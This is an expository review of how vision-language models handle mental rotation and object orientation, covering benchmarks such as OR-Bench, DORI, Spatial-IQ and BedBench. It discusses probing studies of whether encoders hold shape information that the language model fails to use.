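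People can often compare two views of an object by imagining one of them turning, which psychologists call mental rotation. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler introduced the classic experiment in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971). People see two pictures and decide whether they show the same object from different angles or two different objects. The time they need rises in a straight line with the angle $\theta$ between the views:

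$$T=T_0+\frac{\theta}{\omega}$$

Here $T_0$ is the time for everything except the rotation, and $\omega$ is the speed of the imagined turn. The straight line suggests that people imagine the object turning through the angles in between. If they only compared lists of features, there would be no obvious reason for a turn of 120 degrees to add twice as much time as a turn of 60.

### OR-Bench: whether an object has turned, and how far

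*Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) tests models on this kind of comparison with OR-Bench, a set of 2,109 questions about 73 products on a turntable. The camera stays still, and there is a picture for every 5 degrees of rotation. The researchers started with 100 products and dropped those that look nearly the same from several sides, such as a round vase. Most questions ignore the direction of the turn and use the shorter way round, so the angle between two turntable positions $a_1$ and $a_2$ is

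$$\theta=\min(|a_1-a_2|,\;360^\circ-|a_1-a_2|)$$

The test has eight tasks. Twelve models took it without being trained on it, and five people each answered 628 of the questions. A "small" turn is under 60 degrees, a "medium" one is 60 to 120, and a "large" one is over 120.

| Task | Guessing | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50.0% | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
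| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Is it under, exactly or over 90 degrees? | 33.3% | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Exact angle, nine choices | 11.1% | 21.7% | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Exact angle, free answer | 11.1% | 23.7% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Which picture shows a named side? | 33.3% | 54.4% | 75.9% | 100.0% |
| Which of two turns is larger, if either? | 33.3% | 41.7% | 56.4% | 72.1% |
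| Which picture shows the result of a turn? | 25.0% | 29.8% | 37.5% | 87.2% |

GPT-5.4 has the highest average of the models over the eight tasks, 54.4%, compared with 81.8% for people. It trails people most on predicting the result of a turn and comparing a turn with 90 degrees, with a gap of about 50 points on each.

The high scores on the first task do not show that models can recognise a rotation. When the object has not turned, the two pictures are the same image file, so a model only has to notice whether the pictures are identical.

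The same shortcut helps with the size of the turn. The nine angles in the test are 0, 30, 45, 60, 90, 120, 135, 150 and 180 degrees, and they occur equally often. A rule that answers "small" if the pictures are identical and "medium" otherwise would be right for 0, 60, 90 and 120 degrees, which is four of the nine angles, or 44.4%. Ten of the 12 models scored lower. Only GPT-5.4 scored clearly higher, so it can probably tell, to some extent, how far an object has turned.

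### Why so many answers are 90 degrees

Three open models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees 91.8% to 99.6% of the time when the task was to give an exact angle from the list. One of those angles was correct for only a third of the questions. The most common answer was 90 degrees, at 67% to 75%, and it was right only 12.9% of the time.

This pattern seems to come from text. When the researchers removed the pictures and kept the question, 97.5% to 100% of the answers were still 0, 90 or 180. These angles are probably much more common than 135 degrees in writing about turning things. Rounding doesn't explain the pattern, because a model that rounded to the nearest of the three angles would answer 0 for a turn of 30 degrees and 180 for a turn of 150.

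Showing the models the pictures raised accuracy from 11.1% to between 22.2% and 24.7%, but nearly all of the gain came from identical pairs, where the turn was 0 degrees. On six other angles, including 30 and 135 degrees, accuracy was between 0 and 2.5%. Four of the 12 models scored exactly 22.2%, or two out of nine, which is what a rule would score by answering 0 for identical pictures and 90 for everything else.

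Larger commercial models also favour the three angles, which made up 82.0% of GPT-4o's answers and 68.9% of GPT-5.4's. Models in VisGym often repeated the same rotation when they needed a smaller correction, which would also fit a preference for round angles.

People make a different kind of mistake. They might confuse 30 degrees with 45, but they rarely mistake a small turn for a large one, so they score 88.9% on the rough size of a turn and only 56.5% on the exact angle for the same picture pairs. The exact-angle score therefore makes GPT-5.4 look closer to people than it is. GPT-5.4 trails them by 17 points on exact angles in free answers and by 36 on rough size. Rough size probably matters more for a robot that has to turn a mug until its handle is within reach.

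### What the probes recovered

The researchers trained probes on the same three open models to find out whether the models lacked information about the angle or had it but failed to use it. They tested each probe on objects it had not seen in training. One set of probes received the difference between the image encoder's vectors for the two pictures. Another set received the language model's last internal vector before it answers.

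As in MOCHI, the scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect result. For an accuracy $a$ on a task with $C$ choices, the score is

$$100\times\frac{a-1/C}{1-1/C}$$

The table shows the range across the three models. The last row gives results on the same scale for the simple rules described above, which only detect identical pictures.

| | Has it turned? | Rough size | Exact angle |
|---|---|---|---|
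| Probe on the image encoder | 98.0–98.6 | 28.0–30.2 | 15.0–20.1 |
| Probe just before the answer | 100.0 | 15.4–31.5 | 13.0–15.7 |
| Simple rule | 100.0 | 16.7 | 12.5 |

The probes on the image encoders did clearly better than the rule at telling the rough size of a turn, so the encoders contain some information about it. The ordinary accuracy of these probes was about 53%. For exact angles, the probes just before the answer barely beat the rule, so they recovered little beyond whether the pictures were the same.

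The models' answers also failed to use some of the information available to them. On rough size, the probe just before the answer scored 17.3 to 19.2 points higher than the model's own answer, although both used the same vector. Some of this lead may come from the identical pairs. InternVL3.5-8B nearly always recognized when two pictures were the same, yet it scored slightly below chance on rough size, where recognizing identical pairs should have helped. Probes trained on a separate collection of objects also beat the models' answers, so the probes' results were not an artifact of the test's own pictures.

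### Putting the information back as text

If a model has information that it doesn't use, one remedy is to extract the information and state it in the prompt. The researchers built a system called RotationCue that does this:

1. It takes the vectors for both pictures from the eighth layer of the model's image encoder.
2. It combines them into a description of the pair that includes both vectors, their difference and their product.
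3. A small trained network predicts whether the pictures show the same object, whether it has turned, and whether the turn is small, medium or large.
4. A template puts these predictions into words and adds them to the question.
5. The model, which has not changed at all, answers from the pictures and the longer prompt.

The small network was trained on other collections of objects, not on OR-Bench's pictures. The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks. Guessing scores 28.8% and people score 81.8%.

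| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 46.8% | 42.3% | 43.0% |
| Reasoning in words first | 47.1% | 43.1% | 39.7% |
| Predictions from a different question | 44.4% | 38.7% | 42.9% |
| RotationCue | 58.0% | 54.9% | 50.9% |
| Correct information | 65.3% | 63.6% | 59.6% |

RotationCue raised the average scores by 7.9 to 12.6 points and put Qwen3-VL-8B ahead of GPT-5.4. Adding predictions from a different question made the scores slightly worse, so the content of the added text mattered. Asking the models to reason in words before answering had little effect or lowered the scores.

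The largest gains, 21.8 to 28.4 points, were in judging the rough size of a turn. The added text practically states that answer, so these gains mainly measure the small network's performance. The models also improved by 2.6 to 16.2 points at picking the view that a turn would produce. This result is more interesting because the task requires them to apply the added information, not just copy it.

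Even with the correct information, the three models remained at least 16 points below people. A "medium" turn could be 60 or 90 degrees, so the information doesn't always settle the answer, but part of the gap must come from how the models use it. Ordinary fine-tuning on similar data was less effective. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average by 4.4 points but lowered its scores on three other tests of spatial questions by 4.5 to 8.0 points. RotationCue left those scores almost unchanged.

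### DORI: fronts, other objects and normal poses

OR-Bench covers only turns around a vertical axis and usually avoids the question of where an object's front is. Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, test a wider range of skills with DORI, which has 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 13,652 images. About 37% of the images are natural and the rest are synthetic. The questions cover four dimensions, each with coarse and fine versions:

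| Dimension | Example of a coarse question | Example of a fine question |
|---|---|---|
| Where the front points | Does the object face the camera or away from it? | How far is its front from parallel to the image? |
| Rotation | Which way is the shorter turn to face the camera? | How many degrees clockwise is that turn? |
| Relation to other things | Do objects A and B face each other? | How far must B turn to face A? |
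| Normal pose | Is the image the right way up? | Which turn or flip would correct it? |

The prompts define what counts as a front, such as a person's face or a car's headlights, and a box marks the object. Every question also includes the option "cannot be determined", which is the right answer for a ball. Models did better with people and animals than with furniture and containers. This might be because a face makes the front easy to identify, while identifying the front of a cabinet depends on less obvious details.

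In the March 2026 version, the best reported scores among 24 models were 54.2% on coarse questions and 45.0% on fine ones, compared with 25.7% and 16.5% for guessing. The 45.0% is almost certainly wrong. It is listed for GPT-4o, whose listed score on the coarse questions is 19.0%, worse than guessing. Both of GPT-4o's numbers match its results on single tasks, so they probably ended up in the averages column by mistake.

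DORI first appeared in *Right Side Up?*, a paper by Nichols, Tasnim and colleagues (2025). In a later revision, GPT-4o scores 49.0% on coarse questions and 34.5% on fine ones, and the best scores among the 26 models are 64.2% and 42.9%. The revision also changes the results on whether an image is the right way up, with GPT-4.1 rising from 20.0% to 93.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 5.0% to 78.0%. The March paper's conclusion that models cannot recognise an object's normal pose therefore no longer holds for the coarse question.

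For the human scores, 14 experts answered 50 questions of each type. They scored up to 92% in the March version, about 20 points ahead of the best commercial model, and up to 98% in the revision, about 17 points ahead. These human scores aren't comparable with the 54.2%, because the human test offered only three options per question, which makes it easier than the main test.

The revised results for single tasks are more informative than the averages. These are scores on three kinds of fine question:

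| | Angle to the camera | Direction the front points | Turn needed to face another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.5% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 63.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.5% | 65.0% | 8.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Pro are fairly good at judging how an object is oriented relative to the camera, but no better than chance at judging how far it must turn to face another object. The second task requires a model to use the object's frame of reference instead of the camera's. The model also has to work out how far each object is from the camera, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that it misjudged the orientation.

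None of these tests includes the models that did best at finding objects in BOP-Refer. The 3D boxes in BOP-Refer have an orientation, but the scoring is too lenient to show much about whether models get it right. If a model puts a box around a cube in the right place but turns the box by 45 degrees, it still has an overlap of 0.71 with the correct box, well above the strictest threshold of 0.50.

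### Where people struggle too

People scored only 56.5% on exact angles, so matching people does not always require a high score. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, July 2026) reports an even lower human score. The test uses synthetic stacks of identical objects, such as boxes or soup cans. In the task called mental rotation, people and models see two views of one stack, 90 or 180 degrees apart, and count the objects visible in the second view but not in the first.

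People gave the right number 46.4% of the time at 90 degrees and 45.8% at 180. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was not far behind. But the gap became enormous when the answer was a choice among five pictures with different objects coloured in:

| | Number, 90° | Number, 180° | Five pictures, 90° | Five pictures, 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.4% | 45.8% | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.1% | 36.4% | 41.7% | 40.2% |
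| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8% | 35.1% | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.1% | 31.7% | 22.3% | 20.7% |
| Guessing | – | – | 20.0% | 20.0% |

So people can evidently tell which objects the two views share. They probably have trouble keeping track of them all while counting, and a single slip makes the number wrong. With pictures, they can check one object at a time and rule out options.

The models' scores for giving a number may also overstate their ability. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that performed at chance with the five pictures, gave the right number 25.7% of the time at 90 degrees. The correct numbers are often small, so a model that tends to answer with one or two of them will sometimes be right by luck. On the other hand, the instructions for the picture version wrongly described the options as colouring the second view, when they coloured the first. This may have lowered the models' scores,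 though Claude still did clearly better than chance.

The task tests whether people and models can match objects that have been turned. Both views are on the screen, so they don't have to imagine an unseen view, despite the task's name. The task is therefore closer to the odd-one-out test in MOCHI than to predicting how a chair will look after it has turned.

### Do models lack step-by-step vision?

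People take longer to judge larger turns and stay fairly accurate. They can go back to a picture several times and work through it in steps. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025), Budny, Ghods and colleagues propose that models fail because they can't do this. Models reason step by step in text, and the researchers argue that some visual operations, such as turning a shape, are hard to put into words.

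A September 2025 study tested this with pairs of letter-like characters. One character in each pair was rotated, in steps of 10 degrees, and people and models had to decide whether the two were the same or mirror images. Guessing would be right half the time. Recognising the letter doesn't help, because a mirrored R is still recognisably an R. People became slower and slightly less accurate as the angle grew, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply beyond 75 degrees.

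Across the angles, the correlation between people's response times and the models' accuracy was −0.88. This is weaker evidence for the explanation than its size suggests, because it rests on averages for only ten angles, from 0 to 90 degrees. Any two quantities that change steadily with the angle will be strongly correlated, whatever the reason for the change.

The experiments that gave models extra help are better evidence. In a separate counting test, models trained to reason in text were right 99.7% of the time when the shapes were well separated and had different colours. They could name each shape in turn, as "the red one" or "the blue one". When the shapes overlapped, this training made no significant difference. On the rotated characters, OpenAI's o3 was almost perfect once it could use tools to crop and rotate the images.

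The tool makes the character problem much easier, though, because it does the rotation and leaves the model with two upright letters to compare. Rotating a flat character also changes only its angle. But rotating a photograph of a mug just tips the mug over, and no image tool can reveal the far side if the picture doesn't show it.

One OR-Bench result fits the explanation, since reasoning in words barely helped the three open models. Its main scores can't show whether the explanation holds for stronger models, because OR-Bench limited every answer to 32 tokens. GPT-5.4 had little room to work through a turn in steps, and might do better with more. The open models seem to have an additional problem. The probes recovered very little about the exact angle from their image vectors, and further reasoning would start from those same vectors.

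## Is the shape information missing from the models, or present and unused?

A model that picks the wrong mug may not have encoded how wide the handles are, or it may have the widths in its internal vectors but not use them. The first problem calls for a better image encoder, and the second calls for further training of the language model. For rotation, OR-Bench's probes recovered some information about the rough size of a turn that the models' answers did not reflect, but hardly any about the exact angle.

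### How a probe is trained and checked

To find out whether a model encodes the width of a handle, researchers would do the following:

1. Run pictures of many mugs through the frozen model and save its vectors at one layer.
2. Train a probe to predict each handle's width from those vectors.
3. Test the probe on mugs that it did not see in training.
4. Shuffle the widths among the mugs and train again, to see how well the probe does when there is nothing real to learn.

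The test in step 3 needs new mugs because a probe can easily memorise the ones it was trained on. With 80 mugs and vectors of 2,304 numbers, even a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, can fit any assignment of widths to mugs, including a random one. If the test used other pictures of the same mugs, the probe could predict each width from features that identify the mug, without using the handle.

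*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) turned the idea behind step 4 into a measure called selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones owes most of its success to memorising.

Shuffling doesn't rule out every false positive. If mugs with wide handles also tend to be large, the probe can predict handle width from the size of the mug, and shuffling destroys that link along with the real one. The probe can also compute the width itself instead of reading it from the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a powerful enough probe can recover anything computable from the input.

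A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because it may be there in a form the probe can't read. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) trained linear probes to read depth from the layers of Qwen3-VL's language model. Their average error rose from 0.074 at the first layer to 0.907 at the last, but a small non-linear network still read depth from the last layer with an error of 0.074.

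### A probe can succeed where the model isn't looking

Even a carefully checked probe shows only that information is present. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, as seen from the camera. They trained probes to predict the right answer from the model's internal vectors, then replaced each picture with a plain grey one. Guessing between two opposite directions gives 50% accuracy, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 55 to 63%.

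| | Probe | Model, real picture | Model, grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe did best on "above or below" questions, which the model answered equally well without the picture. Liao and colleagues raised the model's score on these questions from 58.5% to 79% by strengthening the relevant signal inside it. The same change helped almost as much with a grey picture, so the improvement is weaker evidence of unused knowledge than it would normally be.

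A built-in preference for "above", which is their explanation, can't fully account for the result. When above and below count equally, the model scored 70.3% with the grey picture, while a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. It must have used clues in the question, probably the names of the objects, since a lamp is more often above a table than below it. The probe could have used the same clues.

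For "in front or behind", the model did worse with the picture than without it, so it evidently used something in the picture that pushed it toward wrong answers. Liao and colleagues found the same broad pattern across fourteen models.

### Which image encoders keep track of rotation?

*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) probed image encoders on a version of Shepard and Metzler's task. Each pair of pictures showed two objects from different directions, and the objects were identical in half of the pairs and mirror images in the rest. A probe had to tell the two cases apart, so guessing would be right half the time.

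The study tested four families of encoder, each in three sizes. One was trained with supervision to assign category labels. The others were an open reproduction of CLIP, and DINOv2 and DINOv3, which train on images without labels or text. The objects were strings of characters, figures made of five to nine cubes, and tables with three to six pieces of fruit. Each version of the task had 20,000 pairs.

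For every layer, the researchers averaged the vectors of all the patches in a picture. The probe then compared the two averages $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$$p(\text{same object})=\sigma\big(h(|f(z_1)-f(z_2)|)\big)$$

Here $f$ is a small network that processes both pictures the same way, $h$ weighs the differences between its outputs, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability.

The supervised encoders did worst overall. CLIP did well on many of the tasks, especially those with characters, and DINOv3, which hadn't learned from text, did about as well on characters. Mason and colleagues suggest that training on category labels teaches an encoder to ignore how an object is turned, since a chair has the same label from any side. But training without labels isn't enough, because another encoder, which had learned to fill in missing parts of pictures, failed at every layer.

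Most encoders did best in their middle layers and lost shape information towards the end, while DINOv3 kept more of it. This could matter for models that answer in words, because many of them use vectors from only one late layer of the encoder. Qwen3-VL uses vectors from three depths of its encoder, which may help.

The task got harder as the rotation became less restricted. When the camera stayed at the same height and only moved around the block figure, every encoder family beat guessing at some layer. When the camera's height could change freely, only the largest DINOv3 succeeded, and only around layer 18. With the fruit, accuracy fell as the camera came down from directly overhead and the pieces began to hide each other.

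These probes may overstate or understate the shape information in the models. Mason and colleagues describe no test with shuffled labels, and their data split doesn't always keep training and test objects separate. They drew ordinary words from a list of 10,000 and trained each probe on about 16,200 pairs, so at least 80% of the words in a typical test had probably also appeared in training. But averaging the patches discards most of the information about where things are, so an encoder that failed on the hardest block figures may still have encoded what the task required.

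### BedBench: counting blocks by colour

BedBench, a test from October 2026, combines several of these methods on the same objects. Each object consists of 10 to 15 coloured or grey blocks and is shown from two opposite sides. The test covered 12 open and four commercial models on 13 tasks, most of which had 100 questions. Thirty people answered one question from each task.

The table gives the best result of any model for each task, so different rows may refer to different models. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common answer.

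| | People | Best model | Fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks of each colour | 93.3% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Name the most common colour or colours | 76.7% | 37.0% | 9.0% |
| Count all the blocks | 76.7% | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Count the different colours | 83.3% | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Find the outline that doesn't fit the object | 76.7% | 55.7% | 37.3% |
| Count the levels | 70.0% | 77.0% | 43.0% |
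| Does the object fit in a given box? | 73.3% | 91.6% | 50.0% |
| Is any column taller than three blocks? | 63.3% | 90.0% | 77.0% |

Averaged over all 13 tasks, people scored 70.0% and the best single model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 51.5%. The fixed answers would score 36.7%. GPT-5 was the only OpenAI model tested, and both OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would do.

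The models clearly beat people on the two yes-or-no questions at the bottom of the table. Their lead on tall columns is less impressive than it looks, because people scored below the 77% they would have got by always answering "no". Each human score is also based on only 30 answers. The 93.3% is 28 correct answers out of 30, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 79% to 98%. Even the low end of that range is far above every model.

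Counting by colour is hard partly because one wrong number makes the whole answer wrong. The average object has 7.7 colours, so a model that counted each colour correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole object right only $0.9^{7.7}\approx 44\%$ of the time. But when the 12 open models answered without reasoning first, they counted only 32.5% of the individual colours correctly. Asking about one colour at a time barely changed this (33.2%), so the length of the answer wasn't the problem.

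The models usually counted too many blocks. One likely reason is that they counted blocks visible from both sides twice. A later check found a block hidden from both sides in only one of the 100 objects, so the pictures nearly always contained enough information.

### What the probe found in Qwen3.5-27B

The researchers examined one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in more depth. These are its results for counting blocks by colour, where every number has to be right:

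| | Objects counted correctly |
|---|---|
| Model, two views of the object | 3.0% |
| Model, the same blocks as flat tiles | 52.4% |
| Probe on the image encoder's output | 61.7% |
| Probe on the language model's input | 65.0% |
| Model after fine-tuning, two views | 68.6% |

For the flat tiles, the researchers laid out an object's blocks as separate coloured squares. Most of the remaining errors came from mistaking gold for yellow. If the two count as one colour, the model scored 89.8% with the tiles but only 6.0% with the 3D object. It can therefore count coloured squares and write down the result. But the tiles don't show which part of the 3D task the model fails at, because they remove the overlap between blocks, the second view and the perspective all at once.

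The probes provide better evidence about that. Each probe trained on 800 objects that were not in the test. It learned which image vectors to use and produced 12 numbers, one per colour. The 65.0% comes from the vectors that enter the language model. By that point the model has already merged the 676 vectors for each view into 169, so the merging did not erase the counts.

An earlier set of probes could easily have led to the conclusion that the shape information is missing. Those probes averaged all the patches in each view, trained on about 80 objects, and got at most 3.5% of objects right with any of the 14 encoders tested. The better design also needed plenty of data. On the language model's input, it scored 28.0% with 200 training objects, 49.7% with 400 and 65.0% with 800, and was still improving at that point.

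But the probe's 65.0% and the model's 3.0% aren't directly comparable, because the probe was trained on 800 objects and the model had no training on the task. Training the language model on the same 800 objects, with the image encoder frozen, raised its score to 68.6%. Since the encoder hadn't changed, its output must already have contained the information needed for those answers. "Unused" therefore means that the language model had not learned to work out the counts from that output, rather than that it had finished counts stored somewhere and failed to use them.

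The results for models of different sizes suggest the same conclusion. Accuracy at counting the different colours rose from 6.0% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 45.2% for the 27B version. Probes for this and similar quantities did about equally well on the smallest and largest encoders, so the larger models seem to make better use of similar visual information.

### Counts that the model can write but doesn't use

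The number of blocks of each colour determines which colour is most common. The fine-tuned model's own counts implied the right answer for 74.6% of objects. When the researchers gave it those counts as text, without the pictures, it named the most common colours correctly 74.2% of the time, compared with only 35.0% when it answered from the pictures.

The model scored 99.0% when it received the correct counts as text, so the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. Yet even for objects it had counted perfectly, it was right only 40.8% of the time when it worked from the pictures. Fine-tuning had taught it to give counts when asked for them, but little of this carried over to a closely related question.

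The same inconsistency appears in models without this training. When the 12 open models named the most common colours, their answers agreed with their own counts for only 21.6% of objects. For the total number of blocks, agreement was no better than chance. A model might likewise be able to describe a handle as wide when asked but fail to use that fact when choosing between two mugs, although BedBench doesn't test this.

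### Taking the pictures away

The researchers also ran three of the models without pictures, which shows how much of a score depends on seeing the object. When asked whether any two touching blocks have the same colour, all three always answered "no" without pictures and scored 51%. With pictures, they scored between 53.0% and 61.4%. When asked for the number of levels, again without pictures, they always answered "three" and scored 43%.

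The most extreme case was a multiple-choice version of counting all the blocks, in which the correct number was always the third of five options. Without the pictures, Gemma 4 31B chose the third option every time and scored 100%, compared with 78.0% when it had the pictures.

A large drop in score without pictures can also mislead. On tall columns, Gemma's score fell from 83.0% to 23.0%, but only because without pictures it always answered "yes", which is usually wrong. Its score with pictures was only 6 points above the 77% it would get by always answering "no". The evidence is clearer for counting different colours. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma got about half of these questions right with pictures and none without, so those scores must depend on the pictures.

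### Lost in the encoder or unused by the language model?

For counts, the evidence suggests that the language model receives the information but fails to use it. *3ViewSense* found a similar gap with stacks of 2 to 38 blocks. A probe on Qwen3-VL-4B's image features gave the exact number 55.8% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the model itself. The paper concludes that the encoder extracts enough information for the task, but that is too strong a conclusion when the probe was wrong 44% of the time. The probe's score also rose from 43.2% with two layers to 55.8% with four, so the larger probe may have done more of the counting itself. In *Grid2Matrix* (2026), probes recovered the contents of large coloured grids that two open models could not write out, but those grids were flat.

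The encoder also seems to preserve the information needed to name an object's parts. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) looked up which words were closest to the image vectors at an animal's ear, leg or tail in LLaVA-type models. The right name typically ranked near the top of the vocabulary. It ranked almost as high when the researchers stopped the language model from combining these patches with the rest of the picture, so most of the information needed to name the part was already in the output of CLIP's encoder.

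The researchers then blocked the same exchange of information inside the encoder instead. The language model made up for most of the loss, and the names became hard to recover only when the exchange was blocked in both the encoder and the language model. A model with a weak encoder can therefore still succeed in some cases, because the language model can use the surrounding patches to rebuild some of what is missing, as long as those patches still contain the necessary clues. This may not work as well for shape words, since "slatted" is much less common in captions than "ear".

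The best evidence that the encoder loses information comes from rotation, because most of the encoders that Mason and colleagues probed lost information about it in their last layers. But VGGT reached human level at matching shapes by adding layers to a DINOv2 encoder, so a poor result from simple comparisons of an encoder's vectors doesn't prove that shape information is missing.

Models can lose information from the caption as well as from the image. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested how well probes could recover spatial relations from CLIP's single vector for a caption. A linear probe scored 0.066 on the study's scale and a non-linear one 0.086, while a linear probe given only an unordered list of the caption's words scored 0.359. The relation therefore seems to be mostly gone from CLIP's final text vector, and improving the image encoder would not restore it.

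None of these probes looked for a property like the width of a handle relative to its mug. BedBench comes closest to a full diagnosis, but it uses artificial blocks, and its main result concerns colour and number. The researchers traced that result to the language model's input in only one model. To test for "wide", a probe would have to predict the width of handles on new mugs whose size and colour are unrelated to it. To show that a model uses the information, researchers would then have to change only the encoded width and check whether the model picks the other mug.
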